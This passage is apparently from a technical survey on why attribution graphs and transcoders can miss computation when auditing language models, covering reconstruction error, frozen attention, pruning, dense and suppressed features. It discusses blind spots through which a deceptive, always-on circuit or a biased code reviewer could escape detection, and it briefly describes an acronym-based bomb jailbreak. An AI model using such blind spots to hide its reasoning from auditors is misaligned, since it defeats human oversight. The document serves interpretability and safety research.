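The errors are also uneven across layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. On ordinary text, the transcoders left 27–32% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, averaged over layers. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. Their recommended design fixes the total number of active features per token and lets training distribute them across layers. Training moved features to the middle layers, but this lowered the error in the worst layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Abstract features are common in middle layers, so a feature for something like "safe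 to merge" is probably in the layers where the transcoder is least accurate.

Larger dictionaries reduce the unexplained share only slowly. In the same experiments, doubling the number of features cut that share by about 11% of its value, and doubling the number of active features cut it by about 9%. If the trend for the total number of features continued, halving the unexplained share would take about 76 times as many features. That is a long extrapolation, because Zhuo and colleagues varied the dictionary size only fourfold.

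### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, each from 0 to 1, to measure how much of a graph consists of readable computation. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The stricter replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths without error nodes.

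The influence matrix $B$ gives the replacement score directly. Every path traced back from the output $t$ ends at either a token $e$ or an error node $r$, so

$$\sum_{e} B_{t,e} + \sum_{r} B_{t,r} = 1$$

and the first sum is the replacement score.

The four-node graph of the code reviewer shows how the replacement and completeness scores differ. Suppose the feature for successful tests (F) contributes 1 instead of 3 to the feature for safe changes (G), and an error node contributes the missing 2. Half of G's input now comes from the error node. G supplies 0.75 of the output's input, so the error node's influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the replacement score is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. In the completeness score, G counts as 0.5, while F and the output count as 1 because no error node feeds them directly. The average of these values, weighted by influence (0.75 for G, 0.44 for F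 and 1 for the output), gives a completeness score of 0.83.

The completeness score is higher than the replacement score because it counts an error only at the node the error enters, while the replacement score counts it against every path that continues from that node. If each node got 90% of its input from readable nodes, only 59% of the influence could be traced back five steps without reaching an error node.

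Real graphs have a similar gap. Zhuo and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B and found completeness between 0.89 and 0.90 but replacement between 0.58 and 0.62, depending on the transcoder. They used ordinary text and kept only prompts whose next token the model predicted correctly, so these averages are weak evidence about prompts like the disguised malware request.

Completeness alone can make two tools look about equally good. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which ends in "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 with per-layer ones, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. With per-layer transcoders, then, well over half of the influence on "telephone" started at or passed through unreadable parts of the graph.

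A tool can also score better by listing more features. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, which they attribute to its 452 active features per token, against 360 or fewer for the others. The score can also stay the same when the replacement model improves. In their five-organisation replication, Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders on the model's final output, which brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but did not raise the replacement score. They also report that error nodes were often too common for them to trace the important circuits.

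### Frozen attention

A graph could score 1 on both measures and still omit the decisive step, because neither measure covers how the model formed its attention patterns.

An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector, and these scores determine the attention pattern. Circuit tracing takes the pattern as given, so a graph shows what information moved but not why the head attended to the tokens it came from.

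Ameisen and colleagues show the consequence with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and from there to the output. These edges are correct but explain very little, because the graph doesn't show why the model took its answer from that token and not from "sad" or "visiting". The likely reason, which researchers already knew from much smaller models, is that an induction head attends to a token because the word before it matches the current word, here "Aunt".

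A multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War gave a similar result. The options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Haiku answered B. The graph attributes this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. With further manual work, the researchers found three features that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that they were crucial to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not the main issue, and say that in many other cases the missing attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

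The code reviewer could have the same problem in a more worrying form. Suppose it attends to the test results when a trusted colleague sent the change, and to a security warning when a stranger did. For the colleague's change, the graph would correctly show a path from the test results to "approve". But the graph might omit the colleague's name, even though the name determined which evidence the model used.

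The usual interventions would not reveal this either, because Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns at their original values during interventions as well as in the graph. If an auditor suppressed the features for the name with those patterns fixed, the model would still take its information from the test results, and the approval would stand. The auditor would have to repeat the intervention and let the attention patterns change.

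### Tracing attention itself

Four months after the original method, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published an extension that explains attention scores in terms of features. It uses the fact that a score, before the head converts the scores into weights, is a product of two residual stream vectors and a fixed matrix. Let $x_q$ be the vector at the token that attends and $x_k$ the vector at the token it attends to. If a sparse autoencoder has broken both into features with activations $a$ and directions $v$, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

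$$x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i^q \, a_j^k \left( v_i^T W_{QK}\, v_j \right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Each term is the amount by which a pair of features, one at the attending token and one at the other token, raised or lowered the score. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of active features, so the researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

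They also need to know which heads carried a given edge. This is hard with transcoders because an edge can skip many layers, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers it spans. Kamath and colleagues therefore place a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer and its attention part is a plain sum over that layer's heads. But edges that pass through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, so the attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only very close to the input.

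The extension fills in most of the "Aunt Sally" example. At the first mention, some heads attend from first names to titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the end of the text, other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only in the attention computation of a chosen 3–10% of the heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers think they had to intervene on so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

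For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Moving those features from one option to another changed the model's answer. An auditor would mainly want to know how the model identified 1945 as correct, but Kamath and colleagues could trace the "correct answer" features only to features for 1945 and for the end of the war. Beyond those, error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so reconstruction error left the question unanswered even though the graph now accounted for attention.

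An example about a banana suggests that attention matters for judgements of correctness more generally. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the graph traces the answer back to rather generic features on the word "banana", which do not explain the difference. A different set of heads carried the information in each case. Some heads attend when two properties fit together and others when they clash, and the same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. When the researchers replaced the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A model might check code against a description in a similar way, and a graph with frozen attention would then leave out the check.

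Scores for pairs of features do not fully explain attention patterns, because how much a head attends to one token also depends on the scores of the others. A head may attend to one token because something lowered the score of another. Kamath and colleagues can see these negative effects, but somebody has to find the important ones by hand.

Other groups have approached attention differently:

- Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which queries and keys meet into a few readable components. A head attends strongly when the features of a query and a key align in one of these components.
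- Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents a replacement model from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that substitutes readable units for the attention blocks as well as the MLP blocks. Attention gets its own nodes in the graph, along with a list of the feature pairs that explain where each one attends. Neuronpedia offers it for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model.
- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to change the model itself, by training it further so that it attends to fewer tokens. In ten graphs for GPT-2, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution.

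Retraining gives an auditor much less to read, but the audit then applies only to the retrained model. A company would have to deploy that version for the result to be useful.

### Pruned nodes

Unlike the other losses, pruning is reversible. The full graph still exists, and an auditor with a particular question can search it.

Pruning makes the graph considerably less complete, usually by about 20% according to Ameisen and colleagues. For the acronym prompt about the "International Advanced Security Group", default pruning left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, counting the pruned nodes as errors. A threshold of 90% left 137 nodes with a completeness of 0.83.

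The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output, regardless of what the auditor is looking for. A feature for the programmer's name could be pruned because features for the programming language, the format of the report and the request for a yes-or-no verdict rank higher. An auditor who suspects that the name affected the output should therefore look up its features in the full graph before concluding that they had no path to the output.

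*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) reports a smaller loss from pruning. It extends circuit tracing to FLUX.1, an image-generation model, and uses the same thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. Pruning reduced the number of nodes by a factor of 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of ten, and raised the relative error by about four percentage points. But the two results are not directly comparable, because Mazur and colleagues removed a much smaller proportion of the nodes than Ameisen and colleagues did, kept all the error nodes, and used a different measure of error.

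*DifFRACT* also shows other ways large graphs lose detail before pruning. Computing the incoming edges of every active feature would take too long, so Mazur and colleagues stop after 1,000 features, which takes about 40 minutes on an H100 chip. They put the contributions of features they have not reached into another kind of error node. They then merge copies of a feature at different positions in the image, which can hide positive and negative effects that cancel. They also freeze attention, and their transcoders cover only 16 of the model's 57 blocks.

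After pruning, a graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people usually read a simplified diagram instead. Ameisen and colleagues do not score their diagrams, because these leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features representing that the prompt is about arithmetic. A graph's score therefore does not apply to the diagram drawn from it. The labels can also be wrong. The researchers could check each addition feature against all 10,000 problems with numbers below 100, which is not possible for features for refusal or danger. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had assigned from text examples. For instance, they had labeled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5.

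### Testing whether the graph matches the model

Completeness and replacement scores describe the local replacement model. Mechanistic faithfulness concerns whether the original model takes the same steps. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets a demanding standard, under which a replacement model should be able to explain the behaviour on its own, and changing something in it should have the same effect as making the same change in the original.

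The ablation test on 20 prompts compared influence with the absolute size of the effects (a correlation of 0.72), so it couldn't show whether a feature that seemed to encourage approval actually discouraged it. Ameisen and colleagues also applied each ablation over just three layers, a choice they call arbitrary.

In a broader test, the researchers made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model at one token, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, or an angle of about 37 degrees between them, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over later layers, where agreement in direction declined gradually and the size of the effects could become completely wrong. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors cause the errors in size, since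 the original model can rescale its residual stream after a change and the replacement cannot. They froze attention in both models, so the test does not measure any disagreement that arises there.

Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct the activations better and give more complete graphs. An auditor therefore can't treat a high completeness score as a sign of faithfulness.

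These results look worse than those in the case studies, where suppressing a feature group usually had the expected effect. But the case studies tested much coarser predictions, mainly whether changing a whole group of features moved other features and the output in the right direction.

One kind of unfaithfulness may follow from the training objective. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small Boolean model whose true circuit the researchers knew. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. The sparsity penalty favours such shortcuts because concatenating nine output vectors of equal length produces a vector only three times as long as one of them. Letting an early feature contribute to many later layers can therefore incur a smaller penalty than activating new features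 in those layers. Zhuo and colleagues saw something consistent with this in Qwen3-8B, where training gave early layers more active features than their low error would suggest. If this happens in large models, a graph might show the code reviewer going straight from a familiar phrase to "approve" when the model actually made an intermediate judgement about safety.

Transcoders can also lose the structure that connects one prompt with another. Lindsey and colleagues point to evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show many separate lookup features, each for a particular combination of inputs. These features may predict the answer to a single sum equally well, but they misrepresent how the model handles numbers in general.

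### What a score allows an auditor to conclude

A replacement score of 0.6 means that 60% of the influence on the output runs from the prompt through readable nodes alone, not that the explanation has a 60% chance of being right. Influence ignores signs, so two error nodes that add 5 and subtract 5 lower the score even though they cancel out. We therefore can't tell from a low score whether the unreadable part changed the decision.

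The score matters more when the auditor finds no problem. If the graph shows a path from the programmer's name to "approve", and suppressing the name's features in the original model reverses the approval, then the auditor has good evidence of a problem even at a score of 0.4. If the graph shows no such path, a low score weakens the evidence that none exists, because the path could run through the part of the computation that the graph doesn't cover.

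The position of the error nodes is then more useful than the average. Each node belongs to a particular layer and token, so an auditor can check whether the most influential ones are on the name, on the disputed lines of code, or somewhere else. Errors on punctuation can matter too. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that the model often stored important information on full stops and line breaks.

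A missing feature can be hard to interpret. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, features for the rhyme word were sometimes active before the model began the line, which indicated that it had planned the ending. These features appeared in about half of the poems examined. In the other half, the model may have written without a plan, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. The graphs could not distinguish between these explanations, and an auditor looking for a hidden intention would face the same ambiguity.

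The companion paper reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The one-quarter figure is from March 2025, covers one model, and reflects the researchers' own judgement of what was satisfying. They warn that an audit with this method would be quite likely to miss computation that matters for safety, and that finding no problem would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

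## Computation spread over many parts or active on every input

Pruning ranks the nodes of a graph one by one, which works well when a few features account for most of the output. But several hundred weak features can together determine an output even though each looks negligible on its own. Features that are active on nearly every input may survive pruning, but they don't look unusual on the prompt under review.

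### When the weak nodes decide

Suppose the graph for the code reviewer's approval has 440 nodes. Forty strong nodes each have 2% of the total influence, or 80% together, and 400 weak nodes each have 0.05%, or 20% together. The default pruning of Ameisen and colleagues keeps the strongest nodes up to about 80% of the total influence, so it would keep the 40 strong nodes and remove all 400 weak ones. The result would not look odd, because the default settings normally remove nine nodes in ten.

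Real graphs do have nodes this weak. For the acronym prompt about the "International Advanced Security Group", Ameisen and colleagues give the number of nodes left at four thresholds. Subtracting each from the next gives the approximate average influence of the nodes in between:

| Nodes, by rank | Share of total influence | Average per node |
|---|---|---|
| 1–27 | 70% | 2.6% |
| 28–55 | 10% | 0.36% |
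| 56–137 | 10% | 0.12% |
| 138–236 | 5% | 0.05% |

The default cutoff falls after node 55. The table leaves out the last 5% of the influence, which comes from even weaker nodes.

Whether the lost 20% matters depends on the signs of the nodes' effects, which the influence measure leaves out. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 440 nodes act directly on the output, and that the absolute sizes of their effects on the preference for "approve" over "reject" add up to 20. Each of the 40 strong nodes then has an effect of size 0.4, and each of the 400 weak ones has an effect of size 0.01. If 19 strong nodes raise this preference and 21 lower it, their effects sum to −0.8. If all the weak nodes raise it, they add 4, so the model approves by a margin of 3.2, even though the nodes left in the auditor's pruned graph add up to a rejection.

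This requires the weak nodes to have the same sign. If their signs were random, their sum would typically be around 0.2 (the square root of 400, times 0.01), and the model would reject the change, as expected from the strong nodes alone. Many weak nodes are therefore dangerous mainly when something aligns them, such as a common cause or a training process that pushed them all towards approval.

The pruned graph would contain a hint of the 400 weak nodes if they had a common cause, but not if their causes were unrelated. Suppose the feature for the programmer's name supplied all their input. Its influence on the output would be 0.2, ten times that of any strong node, because the influence score adds up all paths. The feature would survive pruning, but its edges would not, since they all end at nodes that the algorithm has removed. A node with high influence but no visible route to the output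 is therefore a reason to check the full graph.

Ablating nodes one at a time would not help either, because each weak node changes the margin by only 0.01. The faithfulness test would help, because it overwrites everything outside the proposed circuit at once. If the margin is zero with every node overwritten, the 40 strong nodes have a faithfulness of −0.8 / 3.2 = −0.25, far from the ideal of 1.

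### Heuristics and facts with no single location

Arithmetic is a mild case of distributed computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum and another computes its last digit, and the model combines them to get 95. An auditor who found only the second path could explain the last digit but not why the answer was 95 rather than 85. Both paths were strong enough to appear in the graph, so the risk here is that an auditor stops after finding one.

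*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that a model may store a fact in fragments across many neurons, some of which contribute very little. Each neuron must also help store several facts, so it may be impossible to separate the neurons for one fact from those for another.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) partly confirm this picture in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They switched neurons off and looked at what each one adds to the model's output. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret them. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

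One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

This helps an auditor with labels but makes ablations harder to interpret. If switching off a suspicious neuron leaves the answer unchanged, the neuron may still have contributed to it, because other neurons may contribute enough to produce the same answer without it. The auditor would have to find the whole group and switch off all its neurons together.

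The length of the list depends on the task. Arora and colleagues found short lists of neurons for verb agreement, which is only a choice between two forms of a word. Two analyses from November 2026 gave less convenient results for a model's predictions in general.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP blocks consist of many smaller networks ("experts"), and only a few of them process each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Strongly active neurons also had most of the effect on later computation, and their behaviour was the easiest to describe precisely.

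This is evidence against a large, decisive tail. But the 2.9% rise is an average over text, so it could be nearly zero for most tokens and large for a few, and a reviewer's verdict may be a single token. If the tail mattered for that token, the auditor would also have to account for the activations that are hardest to describe.

The remaining 7.8% still amounts to 320 neurons in each layer for every token, according to the pseudonymous post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). An auditor would have 32,000 such activations per layer to read for a 100-token prompt. The post extends the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and reports the share of neurons each must keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept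 for each token rose about twentyfold.

### Attention spread over several heads

Some attention behaviour has no single head behind it. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a group of heads in GPT-2 Small that together summarise the surrounding text. The output of one head at one position is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_j$ is the head's score for token $j$ and $v_j$ is the vector it copies from that token. The denominator normally makes each token's contribution depend on all the others. In heads that attend broadly and pay little attention to content, however, the denominator stays close to its average for the kind of text the model is processing. The researchers therefore replace it with a value measured on a sample text. Each token then makes an independent contribution, and they can add up the contributions of several heads.

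With this sum, they found neurons in the first layer that respond to properties of the whole context, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. An auditor who examined the heads separately would see several that each attend a little to everything, and might reasonably dismiss them all.

Kamath and colleagues' intervention on "Aunt Sally" had to cover 3–10% of the heads, which suggests that larger models spread attention computations in a similar way. Parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simple components, is one way to study attention without dividing it by head. Braun and colleagues used it to find components of attention layers that span several heads and have recognisable functions.

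### Feature splitting

A dictionary can also make a computation look more distributed than it is. In feature splitting, a dictionary represents one concept with several narrower features, and larger dictionaries tend to do this more.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) report in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many features in the final layer of Gemma 2 2B promote next tokens with a particular first letter. One feature for "c" raises the scores of a broad range of short tokens and is active on 14% of all tokens. Another mainly promotes tokens that begin with "cu" and is active on 0.6%. The researchers suspect that the frequency of letter combinations causes this difference.

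The effect on pruning depends on how many of the narrower features are active together. If a larger dictionary replaced a feature with 2% of the influence with 40 features, all active on the same prompt, each might have 0.05% and be pruned, even though the model had not changed. If only one of the 40 were active on any prompt, it would keep the full 2%. But then the graphs for two prompts could have no features in common even if the model used the same mechanism on both, and an auditor who compared the graphs might conclude that the mechanisms were different.

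Grouping similar features into supernodes partly fixes this problem, as with the three features for "Digital" in the acronym example. But grouping the nodes left after pruning cannot recover those already lost, and similar labels are not a safe basis for grouping. An experiment published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examined ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer when the researchers altered its activation. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed to be about blue, but the text that activated one of them most strongly was not specific to blue. The researchers picked groups with this pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is. Still, an auditor should test similar features before adding up their influence.

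Braun and colleagues report less feature splitting with parameter decomposition than with transcoders. Their evidence comes from a small model with 67 million parameters.

### Features that are active on most tokens

Researchers usually call a dictionary feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. For some time it was unclear whether dense features were part of the model or a defect of dictionary training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the same dense features recurred in different dictionaries for GPT-2 small. One grew more active later in the text and was active on about 40% of tokens, another grew less active, and a third was related to repetition. Some came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, which the paper attributed to a failure of training.

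Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are just a by-product of training. They removed all the directions spanned by the dense features from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new sparse autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new autoencoder learned dense features as before. The result held for two dictionary sizes. If dense features were just a by-product, they should have appeared in both cases.

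Most features that were active on more than 30% of tokens had a near-exact opposite. A simpler explanation for these pairs is that a feature's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

Some dense features track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is information a model needs at every token. Others distinguish content words, such as nouns and verbs, from function words, or make the next token more likely to start with a particular letter. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they think some may be noisy mixtures of rarer ones.

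Two kinds of feature are especially hard to audit. The first seems to change its meaning with the context. A pair of opposite features in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one feature of such a pair and asked a language model to judge which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the judge couldn't decide in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The features may act as registers that hold whatever topic is current. They could also stand for something general that nobody has managed to describe, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. In either case, a fixed label would mislead an auditor. For example, a feature that meant "written by a trusted colleague"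 in one code review could mean "changes the login page" in the next.

The second kind affects how confident the model is. These features have little direct effect on the scores of next tokens. Removing one pair nevertheless made the model's predictions more certain, and the effect shrank substantially when the researchers froze the normalisation step. The features apparently work by changing how much that step rescales everything else. Attribution graphs also freeze this step, so a feature that worked this way could have almost no influence in a graph while still affecting how confident the model is in its answer.

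Even a dense feature with a strong, simple effect is easy to overlook. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on every code review and always adds 2 to the model's preference for "approve". The graph shows it with the correct weight. But an auditor who compares sound approvals with unsound ones would discard it because it is the same in both, and an alarm for unusual features would never go off. Without this feature, the model would reject every change that it now approves by a margin of less than 2. The feature therefore explains why the model is lenient, but an auditor can't discover this by comparing the model's reviews with each other.

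Dense features are also hard to label from the texts that activate them, and sparsity penalties discourage a dictionary from learning them. A feature active on half of all tokens incurs a penalty about 5,000 times as often as one active on one token in 10,000. Some researchers have added further penalties to remove dense features. If the signal these features capture comes from the model, as the retraining test indicates, a dictionary without them must either split that signal among other features or leave it in the reconstruction error.

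### Can a method separate circuits that are always on?

When Braun and colleagues released their version of parameter decomposition in May 2026, a reader objected that methods of this kind look for components that matter on only a small share of tokens, while the most important circuits are probably useful on many. In ordinary training text, a circuit for playing a deceptive character who tries not to get caught might be active on one token in 10,000. If later training turned the model into such a character, the same circuit could be active much more often. The method would then be least suited to finding the circuit that matters most to an auditor. The reader also doubted that transformers are very sparse, but did not rule out that small ones have sparse explanations.

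The developers replied that their method can find components that matter almost everywhere. In one attention layer, it captured the general behaviour of attending to the previous token with just two components, both of which the model used on practically every token. They conceded that the method would have trouble if many circuits in a layer were all in use at every position of every prompt. In theory, it should be able to separate circuits that are sometimes off, unless they always switch on and off together. They didn't know whether it could do so in practice for two circuits that are both active on a large share of tokens.

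A simplified calculation shows why the boundary lies there. Suppose two circuits are each in use on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently of one another. A correct decomposition has one component per circuit and needs $2p$ components per token on average. A wrong one mixes the circuits, so that both of its components are necessary whenever either circuit is in use. It needs $2(1 - (1-p)^2)$. Training favours the decomposition that needs fewer components, and the advantage of the correct one is

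$$2(1-(1-p)^2) - 2p = 2p(1-p)$$

For circuits in use half the time, the advantage is 0.5 components per token. It falls to 0.18 at 90%, about 0.002 at 99.9%, and zero for circuits that are always on. It is also zero if the two circuits are always in use on the same tokens, since both decompositions then need $2p$ components per token. Training therefore favors separating circuits that are on most of the time, but less strongly as they approach constant use.

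Dictionaries of features have the same problem. Sun and colleagues warn that dense features may collectively cover the right directions without individually matching the model's own dense signals, because those signals occur together so often that many different combinations reconstruct them equally well.

The reply answers the claim that frequent use alone hides a circuit. It doesn't settle whether a persistent deceptive character could stay hidden if its circuits ran on every token alongside other circuits that also did. The small model that Braun and colleagues decomposed had only learned to predict general text, so it had no such character to test.

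An auditor can improve the odds of detecting a suspected circuit by choosing text on which it would sometimes be off. If later training has left the circuit always on, the model from before that training may be the only comparison in which it is off. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares fine-tuned models with their originals neuron by neuron.

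## Features whose absence decides the output

An attribution graph has nodes for features that are active on every input, but none for suppressed features, which would have been active on the input if other features had not inhibited them. A suppressed feature's inactivity can still be the reason for the output.

### How a graph loses a refusal

Suppose an assistant model has a refusal feature with a threshold of 1.5. The format of the conversation always gives this feature an input of +3. When the question is about something familiar, a "known entity" feature contributes −4, so the refusal feature's pre-activation is

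$$h = 3 - 4 = -1$$

That is below the threshold, so the feature stays off. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 5, "I" (the first word of "I apologize") has a logit of 1, and each unit of the refusal feature's activation adds 2 to the logit of "I". The model then gives the correct answer, because its logit is higher. Without the −4, the refusal feature would have an activation of 3, which would raise the logit of "I" to 7, and the model would refuse.

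The graph for the answer has neither the +3 nor the −4, because an edge needs a node at both ends. If the "known entity" feature does nothing on this prompt except suppress the refusal, it has no path to the output, so pruning removes it too. The completeness and replacement scores would still be perfect, because this example has no error nodes.

### The "can't answer" circuit

The best-known real case is in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their companion paper on that model, Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball". When they asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name they had invented, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

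The apology comes from later training. When the researchers gave the model the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without formatting it as a conversation, it continued with "pickleball". A sentence like that usually ends with a sport, so guessing one is good text prediction. Developers then train the model not to guess when it acts as an assistant.

In the graph for the Batkin question, features related to sport promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them and starts the apology. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant directly activate the "can't answer" features, so declining seems to be the default. "Unknown name" features also activate them. The tokens of the name and a general feature for first names activate the "unknown name" features, which suggests that the model treats a name as unfamiliar unless something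 overrides this.

On the Michael Jordan prompt, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, and all of these inhibit the "can't answer" group. The researchers found this by tracing the inputs of the "can't answer" features on that prompt, and they knew which features to trace only from the Batkin prompt. Some features in the "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups were silent and others only weaker, and the groups as a whole were at most 10% as active as on the Batkin prompt.

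The researchers then changed one group of features at a time. The strengths in the table are multiples of the features' ordinary activation.

| Question about | Features changed | Strength | Most likely start of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | none | – | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "can't answer" | +20× | refusal (54%), "Basketball" (34%) |
| Jordan | "known answer" | −20× | words such as "Hypothetical" |
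| Jordan | "unknown name" | +20× | "Basketball" (99%) |
| Batkin | none | – | refusal (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "known answer" | +5× | "Chess" (51%), refusal (9%) |
| Batkin | "can't answer" | −10× | "Chess" (39%) |
| Batkin | "unknown name" | −20× | "Chess" (88%) |

Most rows fit the proposed circuit, but one clearly does not. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, even at strengths that began to break the model. The other effects appeared only at strengths far above those the features reach on their own. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

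This circuit suggests one way that hallucinations arise. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image classification that he did not write, but it declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inhibited the "can't answer" group. The model apparently answered because it recognised his name, although it couldn't recall a paper. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features, Haiku named the same paper but added a correction about its authorship, and with stronger suppression it declined. Activating these features for Batson had the opposite effect, and at +15× the model invented a book called "The Batson Principle".

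A graph for the false citation would mostly show why the model picked that paper, for example because features for deep learning were active. The paper was a reasonable guess for someone in Karpathy's field. The model erred because nothing stopped it from guessing, and an auditor who read only the active path to the paper's title would miss this.

Other models may not work the same way. The post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in that model and confirmed their effects by intervention, though only in English. But *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a model with an internal direction that perfectly separates invented entities from real ones but lowers the scores of refusal tokens. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model tended to copy the start of the name. The part of its activation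 unrelated to detection was typically about twelve times larger than the detection signal. So an auditor who finds a feature for unfamiliar names still has to test whether it encourages refusal.

### Held down or never triggered

Lindsey and colleagues found another suppressed response when they asked Haiku for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku refused with its usual apology. Haiku also has features for warning a user, but its features for the assistant role and for refusal inhibited them. When the researchers suppressed the features for the conversation format, the apology disappeared and Haiku immediately wrote a warning in capital letters. The researchers suspect that training favoured the standard apology so strongly that it displaced a more useful reply.

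A feature can also be inactive because nothing activated it. In one jailbreak, a user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase and asked Haiku to decode it and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word, began to comply, and refused only after its first sentence. The graph could not show why Haiku had not refused sooner. The researchers searched by hand and found two features related to refusal or harmful requests that were active on the decoded word, but only at about 30% and 10% of their level on a direct request. Features for bombs and for instructions were also active, but features for making a bomb were not.

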